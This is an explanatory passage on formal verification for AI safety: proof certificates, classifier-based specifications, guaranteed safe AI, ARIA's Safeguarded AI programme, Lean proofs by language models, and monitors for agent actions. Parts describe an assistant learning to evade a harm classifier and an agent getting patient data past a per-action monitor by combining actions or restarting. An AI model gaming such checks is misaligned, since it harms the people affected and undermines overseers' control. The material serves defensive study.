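Suppose retraining slightly changes the example network's output, to y = 1.01·h1 − h2. Both old vectors still work, and the largest value at the active leaf rises only from −0.25 to −0.24. The checker can accept the old proof for the new network without search.

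A larger change can break a vector even if the property remains true. Suppose the new network has h1 = ReLU(2x), h2 = ReLU(x) and y = h1 − 2·h2, so y is still always 0. The vector for the inactive leaf survives. At the active leaf, the old vector (1, −1, 1) now gives:

x − h2 + a1 − a2 − y = 0

The left-hand side can be as large as 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.75, so there is no contradiction. The verifier has to find a new vector, such as (1, −1, 2), but doesn't need a new split.

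*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) uses this idea in a complete verifier. After the network is updated, the verifier starts its search from a modified version of the old tree instead of from a single node. It also chooses new splits according to how useful similar splits were in the old proof. The verifier rechecks the leaves with the new weights, so a poor starting tree can slow verification but can't cause it to accept a false property.

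Another option is to prove that the two networks behave almost alike. If the old network satisfies y ≤ 0.2 and the new output never exceeds the old one by more than 0.05, the new network satisfies y ≤ 0.25. Proving the 0.05 bound requires a query that includes both networks, which is worthwhile only if the engineer has several properties to carry over.

All these methods assume that the new network resembles the old one. If an engineer retrains a network from different random weights, neuron 17 may do something unrelated to what it did before, and the old tree is no better than a guess.

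Part of a proof about a whole system can remain valid after the network is retrained. In the crosswind example, the proof that the car stays on the road uses only one fact about the network, a limit on its output. After retraining, the solver has to prove that limit again, but the argument about the car's motion does not change. Similarly, an engineer who retrains a controller can keep its barrier function and recheck only the condition about the next state.

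### A classifier in place of a formula

If nobody can write down the output condition, an engineer can train a classifier on people's judgements and use it in place of the condition. The property becomes "for every allowed input, the classifier does not flag the output". This is an exact statement about two networks, so a verifier can try to prove it. The neuron patterns that Geng and colleagues used to describe digits are another kind of learned specification.

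What such a proof implies about harm depends on the classifier's mistakes. Harm can occur in two ways, with or without an objection from the classifier:

P(harm) = P(harm and objection) + P(harm and no objection)

If a certificate shows that the classifier never objects, the probability that harm occurs and the classifier objects is 0. The probability of harm is then at most the probability that harm occurs and the classifier misses it.

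An engineer can't use a classifier's test results to work out how often an assistant will give harmful answers after it is retrained to satisfy that classifier. Suppose an assistant gives harmful answers to 2% of requests and the classifier misses 1% of those answers in a test, so that missed harmful answers occur in 0.02% of requests. The engineer retrains the assistant until the classifier flags none of its answers, and obtains a certificate that this is so. The assistant may have learned to refuse the requests that used to lead to flagged answers, which would reduce harmful answers to about 0.02% of requests. But the certificate would be equally valid if the assistant had learned to word the same harmful answers so that the classifier misses them, and the rate would then still be 2%.

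The certified assistant gives no answers that the classifier flags, so the classifier misses 100% of the harmful answers the assistant still gives, even though it missed 1% in the test.

Optimisation makes this worse because it searches for outputs that score well and pass the check. Suppose a system outputs a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. People consider anything above 0.25 harmful, but the classifier flags only numbers above 0.3. At first, 5% of outputs are harmful but not flagged. If training rewards large outputs and penalises flagged ones, the outputs will move towards 0.3, where nearly all of them are harmful but not flagged.

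People, or a test that played no part in training, must therefore measure the missed harm in the finished system's outputs. A random sample with no harmful outputs would put an upper limit on the rate of harm, but that limit would be the same without the certificate.

The certificate adds protection against inputs that a random sample would probably miss. It guarantees that no allowed input leads to instructions the classifier would recognise as dangerous, so an attacker can't find one by searching. It doesn't cover dangerous instructions that the classifier fails to recognise.

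A more cautious classifier, which objects whenever it is unsure, misses less harm but also rules out more useful outputs. For a language model, proving that any such classifier never objects is also far beyond complete search. (A filter that blocks every output to which the classifier objects makes the property true of the released outputs without this proof.)

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

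Some researchers want certificates to cover an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI much more capable than people. However intelligent the system is, it can't do what a correct proof has shown to be impossible. The system could also help find the proof, since people would only have to trust the checker.

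David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee depends on all three. The probability of harm is at most r + m + s, where r is the proved limit on the probability, under the world model, that the system violates the specification, m is the probability that the world departs from the model in a way that matters, and s is the probability that harm occurs even though the system meets the specification. If r is one in a million but m and s are each 1%, the limit is slightly over 2%, and proving a value of r a thousand times smaller would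 barely change it. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can make m and s small, or even estimate them.

#### The world model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive a proof. He adds that even with such rules, software would rarely have accurate enough data about the starting conditions. He points out that engineers have known about these limits for decades.

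*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar objection to proposals that need a detailed model of biology. The speaker estimates that these proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because the function of much of our RNA is still unknown.

Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be complete if it allows for everything it leaves out. For example, in the halving and doubling system from the previous section, x doubled with probability 1/3, and V(x) = |x| was a valid supermartingale. If the engineer knows only that the probability p of doubling is at most 1/3, the average value of V after one step is (0.5 + 1.5p)|x|. This never exceeds |x|, so the same certificate covers every possible p. If p could be 0.4, the average would rise by 10% per step and the certificate would fail.

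This reply is convincing when somebody can justify the range, as engineers often can for a motor or a battery. For the effects of a new molecule on the human body, a justifiable range might include serious harm for every molecule, and the verifier would then have to reject them all.

Another safeguard is to compare the model with reality while the system runs. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller. If observations don't fit the model, the backup can take over. But the backup must be able to keep the system safe from that point on, which also requires a model, and it can't undo harm that happened before the monitor detected the mismatch.

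#### The specification

A specification for a narrow task can be fairly simple. Ammann gives the example of a limit on how much the system may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For a power grid, this might mean that the controller raises the chance of a blackout in the next day by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

But such a formula needs a definition of harm, and a classifier can't supply a reliable one for the reasons above. There is also no purely technical answer to how much risk is acceptable. Ammann treats this as an open problem and wants the people affected to help decide, even when they disagree or can't fully state their preferences.

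A possible reply is that the specification can permit only outcomes that everyone considers safe, without defining harm in general. For example, it might require a grid controller to keep voltages within a range that engineers already accept. This works best for systems with a limited job. Under a rule this strict, an assistant meant to answer any question would have to refuse most questions.

#### The verifier

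The main obstacle for people who write proofs has been the amount of work involved. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year.

AI may considerably reduce the work of writing proofs. Ammann cites a benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications on which general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In another project, AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Both results are about ordinary programs, where somebody had already stated precisely what the code should do, so they don't show that AI can find proofs about large neural networks.

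Tegmark proposes replacing the network with code that is easier to verify. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm as Python code, and the researchers proved in the verification language Dafny that it adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a short exact algorithm, but nobody knows whether most of what a language model does can be written as a program that people could specify and verify. Gross and colleagues found noise they couldn't explain compactly even in the small transformers they studied.

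In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points and accepted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he draws a different conclusion because he expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems with much better mathematical abilities. Those abilities would make proofs easier to produce and might lead to better models, but they would not by themselves supply the missing measurements of the physical world. His reply is therefore a better answer to the objection about verifiers than to the objection about world models.

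There is also an economic objection. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this is no substitute for making general AI systems safe. Developers who offered only verified tools would struggle to compete with those who offered general systems. In response, Tegmark proposes a law against deploying artificial general intelligence without a quantitative safety limit, just as companies can't sell drugs without evidence about their risks. This would remove the competitive disadvantage only where governments passed and enforced such a law.

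### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and should end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act only when there was mathematical evidence that its actions were safe. Successful demonstrations were then meant to help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

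The plan had parts for tools, machine learning and applications. Nine teams began work on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part later that year and moved the money to the tools. It had intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the AI capabilities that a gatekeeper would need. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the required capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that the selection process would probably have ended without a winner.

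ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes this to AI advancing faster than projected, which meant the programme could no longer assume that developers would keep dangerous general-purpose AI from becoming openly available. The programme needed that assumption because a gatekeeper protects only against systems that people choose to run behind it.

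Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple, who remains as an adviser. In her programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann acknowledges that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now emphasises making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This is a narrower goal than guaranteed safe AI, because a verified firewall can stop certain attacks by an AI but doesn't make the AI safe.

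It makes sense to start there because the behaviour of software is much easier to model than that of a cell or an economy, and many security requirements already have precise definitions. The US defence research agency DARPA also set a precedent between 2012 and 2017 by funding verified flight-control software, including for a crewed helicopter, that expert attackers couldn't break into.

ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under ARIA's call for further proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each verified system. These attacks can expose a wrong assumption or an incomplete specification that a proof checker would accept. Ammann writes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for real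 systems remains hard.

The tools are still under development. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result of the theory work as a single dissertation-length document that defines languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. Some of the theory projects have closed, but others are still running, including one led by Abate on certifying AI agents and one led by Giacobbe on supermartingale certificates.

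The planned software would store models and proofs together in a database that accepts a theorem only if its proof passes a checker. Adding new facts would not require rechecking the whole database. If the software works, engineers could track which proofs remain valid after each change to a model or specification, as they can already do on a small scale with clauses and Farkas vectors.

One of the application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes mathematically, and identified where AI could help. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems for those uses. ARIA's account of the programme mentions no AI system in use with a quantitative safety guarantee, which was the original aim for applications.

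Ammann lists several questions the programme has yet to answer. Two are how much AI can help with proofs if people can't fully trust it, and whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. Others are how quickly the methods can move beyond cybersecurity, and whether progress will justify a further round of funding for applications in 2027.

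## Checking each output instead of the whole model

An engineer who can't prove that a network always answers correctly can check each answer instead. The unverified network returns each answer with a certificate that the answer is correct, and the system releases the answer only if a checker accepts the certificate.

Suppose a network returns an answer y and a certificate c for the input x. The combined system g works as follows:

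- g(x) = y if the checker accepts x, y and c
- g(x) = "no answer" otherwise

If the checker is sound, g(x) is either correct or "no answer" for every x. This covers all inputs, like a verifier's result, but it depends only on the checker. It stays true if someone retrains the network or runs it on a computer that rounds differently, because the checker examines the output that the network actually produced. (A cryptographic proof of inference does the opposite, since it shows which network produced an answer but not whether the answer is right.)

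Checking each output does not guarantee that an answer will arrive. g would be safe even if the network output only nonsense. A proof over all inputs establishes before deployment that the network will never violate the property, which matters most for systems that have to act. If an aircraft controller's advice fails its check, the engineer needs a backup that can steer the aircraft and is safe on its own.

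The method also needs a property that a single answer can violate. The rule that a higher income never lowers a credit score compares two runs, so no single score can break it. The checker also needs a formula for what counts as a good answer, so the method can't be used when nobody can write one.

If no certificate passes, the system can try again, send the question to another solver or a person, or refuse to answer. With a sound checker, it can safely try any number of times. But if a checker wrongly accepts one bad certificate in a thousand, a network that makes a thousand independent bad attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

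### A learned solver that writes resolution proofs

A network trained only to predict whether a formula is satisfiable gives the user nothing to check when it answers "unsatisfiable". Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability*, built a network called NeuRes that has to supply a certificate for either answer. At each step, it does two things:

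1. It picks two clauses. Ordinary code resolves them and adds the result to the formula.
2. It proposes a value for every variable, and ordinary code tests whether these values satisfy the formula.

NeuRes stops when it derives the empty clause, finds a satisfying assignment or runs out of steps. If it runs out of steps, it returns no verdict.

In the earlier formula, whose clauses are "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or c" and "not a or not c", resolving the first two gives "a", a useful first step. Resolving the first and third gives "b or c", which also follows but doesn't help. A bad choice therefore wastes a step but can't add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula.

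Ghanem and colleagues trained NeuRes on 8,000 unsatisfiable formulas with 10 to 40 variables and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The best version, which updates its numerical description of every clause after each step, proved 95.2% of them unsatisfiable. Without these updates, the same design proved 25.4%.

The step limit in this test was four times the length of a proof that a conventional solver had already found. A user with a new formula would have to choose the limit some other way. The formulas are also tiny by the standards of ordinary SAT solvers. Better training can't overcome Haken's bound for pigeonhole formulas.

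Checking a proof takes little compute, which also helped with training. Whenever NeuRes found a shorter proof than the conventional solver's, that proof became the new training example. This reduced the total size of the training proofs by about 32%.

### Language models that write Lean proofs

Language models can do the same for mathematics. The model writes a proof in Lean, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step. If the check fails, the model can use the error message to revise the proof.

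These systems improved quickly in 2026. At the start of June, the leading system on Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems had solved 45. By the start of September, a different system led with 264. These are running totals of submitted solutions, not success rates.

OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems on 1 August 2026, each with a Lean proof (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release included Lean versions of "many of the proofs", and the company promised to add more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156 of the 372. The share was still about 42% in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI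 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

For the other 58%, readers have to check the argument themselves. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

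Errors can spread further in prose proofs, because one manuscript can cite another that nobody has checked. Leech and colleagues give the example of a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. A complete Lean proof has to include everything it relies on, down to the axioms.

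OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and more than 90% of them led to no published result. If OpenAI had published only results with complete Lean proofs, failed attempts would have used computing time but could not have led to a false theorem.

### Does the formal statement match the problem?

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses the original problem. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the 42%.

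A mismatch can be hard to see. This statement looks like a claim that subtracting one whole number from another never gives a negative result:

```
theorem difference (a b : ℕ) : a - b ≥ 0
```

The claim is false with ordinary subtraction, because 2 − 3 = −1. But ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which have no negatives, and Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 there. The formal statement is therefore true, and Lean accepts a one-line proof of it.

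The safest statements use definitions that other people have already written and tested. One of OpenAI's results rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function with a real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which leaves little room for error. A statement that needs many new definitions is harder to review, because a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means.

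Another precaution is to settle the statement before starting the proof, so that nobody can weaken it to make the proof easier. M2F, a system by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) that translates whole textbooks and papers into Lean, has a separate stage for the statements.

A much larger proof shows how far these checks can go. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, which is far too long for anyone to read. The checks covered four possible problems:

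- *A wrong statement.* The theorem is identical to the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.
- *A hidden assumption.* Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.
- *A bug in the checker.* Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of them have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.
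- *Malicious code in the Lean files.* The checkers read an exported copy of the proof that can't run any code.

One of the checkers took about 28 minutes and another took just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib then certified both the statement and the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

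A proof can also pass a checker without helping people understand why the result is true. Alpöge acknowledged that the proof uses methods outside his field that he doesn't fully understand, and he wants to make it readable.

### Programs with proofs

A verified program has three parts, and a language model can write any of them:

- the specification, which states what the program should do
- the program
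- the proof that the program meets the specification.

The specification is the hardest part to check automatically. Suppose a model writes a specification that only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. To rule out such programs, the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

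Success rates depend heavily on which of the specification, program and proof the model has to write. Zhe Ye and colleagues tested each part separately in *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. In the benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications that Ammann cites, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) supplied the specification and asked for both the program and the proof. They also reported results for an older set of Dafny tasks, where the model is given both the specification and the program.

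| What the model had to write | Language | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Lean | 51.0% |
| Program | Lean | 61.4% |
| Proof | Lean | 3.6% |
| Program and proof | Dafny | 82% |
| Program and proof | Verus (for Rust) | 44% |
| Program and proof | Lean | 27% |
| Proof hints only | Dafny | 96% |

The first three rows are for the best model in the first version of *VERINA*, with one attempt per task. All these results are from 2025, so the models of late 2026 can probably do better.

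The languages also differ in how much of the proof the model has to write. In Dafny, an SMT solver finds most of the proof, so the model often only has to add hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the model usually has to supply more of the argument. Dafny makes the model's task easier but has a larger trusted base, because its users normally trust the solver without checking a certificate.

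Amitayush Thakur and colleagues tested the whole process in *CLEVER* (2025). The model first had to write a specification without seeing the human-written one, then prove the two equivalent. Next, it had to write a program and prove it correct. The best method completed both stages for only one of the 161 problems. The equivalence proof is a strong test of a specification, but it works only in a benchmark, because an engineer who already had a correct specification wouldn't need the model to write one.

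### Self-proving models

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a model to convince a fixed checker, called the verifier. The proofs are interactive, meaning the verifier can question the model before deciding.

A verifier can sometimes check a claim by asking the prover questions, even when nobody knows a short written certificate for it. Suppose a prover claims that two road networks are different, meaning that no renaming of the towns turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks at random, renames its towns at random and asks the prover which network it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same, it can only guess and will be wrong half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

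A self-proving model gives an answer and then acts as the prover. Two separate conditions apply:

- *Success on average.* For an input drawn from a stated distribution, the model gives a correct answer and convinces the verifier with probability at least β.
- *Soundness on every input.* For any input and any wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with probability greater than s.

Training can raise β but doesn't affect s, which depends only on the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same distinction. If s is one in a million, a prover that can try a million times has a good chance of succeeding at least once, so when s isn't 0, the verifier should limit the number of attempts or ask more questions.

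Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6 and the proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 1. The verifier checks two facts:

1. 6 divides both 12 and 18.
2. −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6.

Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide the left-hand side of the second line, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. This proof takes a single message and involves no chance, so s is 0.

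A small transformer with 6.3 million parameters was trained in two ways. In transcript learning, the model imitates proofs that the verifier is known to accept, which a conventional program can generate. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs and learns from those that the verifier accepts. Reinforcement learning needs a model that can already produce some accepted proofs, so it came after transcript learning.

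Transcript learning produced a model that proved its answer for 60.3% of inputs, and verifier feedback raised this to 78.3%. Adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to the training transcripts instead raised it to 96.0%, without verifier feedback. A transformer trained only to give the answer was right almost every time but couldn't prove its answers. Finding the proof was therefore harder for these models than finding the answer, so a system that releases only proved answers will withhold many correct ones.

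The 96.0% is an average over the test inputs. A user whose questions all come from the other 4% would never get a proved answer, but they also wouldn't get a wrong answer with an accepted proof.

This protection depends on a verifier that people wrote and can show to be sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on hand-written verifiers, and studies learned ones instead. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) also trains the verifier with the prover, and acknowledges that the protocol may not be mathematically sound. A learned verifier could handle questions that have no formal definition of a correct answer. But a prover trained to convince it may learn to exploit its mistakes, as an assistant trained to satisfy a classifier may.

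### Checking an agent's actions

An AI agent uses tools to read files, send messages or make payments. A program called a monitor can compare each proposed action with a formal policy and block any that the policy doesn't allow. Amazon designed its policy language Cedar for such decisions about who may do what. Cedar's developers proved in Lean that a rule forbidding an action always overrides the rules that permit it.

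A policy about single actions can miss what the actions do together. Suppose an agent works for a medical clinic under two rules:

- It may read any file, because staff ask it about patients.
- It may send email to any address, because it orders supplies.

The clinic also intends patient data to stay in the building. The agent reads a patient's file and then emails the contents to a supplier. Each action passes its check, but together they break the intended rule.

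The repair is a property of the whole history of actions:

for all i < j, if action i reads a patient file, then action j does not send email outside the clinic.

The monitor doesn't have to store the whole history to enforce this. It needs only one bit, r, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 when the agent reads a patient file. The monitor blocks outside email whenever r = 1. To see that this is enough, note that r is 1 exactly when some earlier action has read a patient file. This is true at the start, and every action keeps it true. So if the monitor allows an outside email, the agent can't have read a patient file before sending it. (A daily spending limit works the same way, with a running total in place of the bit.)

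The new rule still has a gap if the bit returns to 0 when the agent restarts. The agent could copy the patient's file into an ordinary file, restart, read the copy and email it. Neither session breaks the rule by itself. To prevent this, the monitor can label every file the agent writes while r = 1 as a patient file. If several agents share files, the monitor has to apply the same labels for every agent.

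The rule also blocks harmless email, such as an order for printer paper, once the agent has read a single patient file. The clinic could let a person approve these messages, or give the ordering to a separate agent that never sees patient data.

Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only watch and stop a system can enforce only safety properties. "The agent eventually answers every patient" is a liveness property, and no finite history violates it, because the answer could still come later. A 24-hour deadline would let the monitor detect a violation, but the monitor still couldn't make the agent reply by blocking its actions.

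The monitor also has to determine what each action will do. This is easy for "send this text to this address" but much harder when the action is to run a program the agent has just written. The agent can attach a proof that the program obeys the policy, as in proof-carrying code. Otherwise, the clinic can run the program on a computer with no access to patient files or email.
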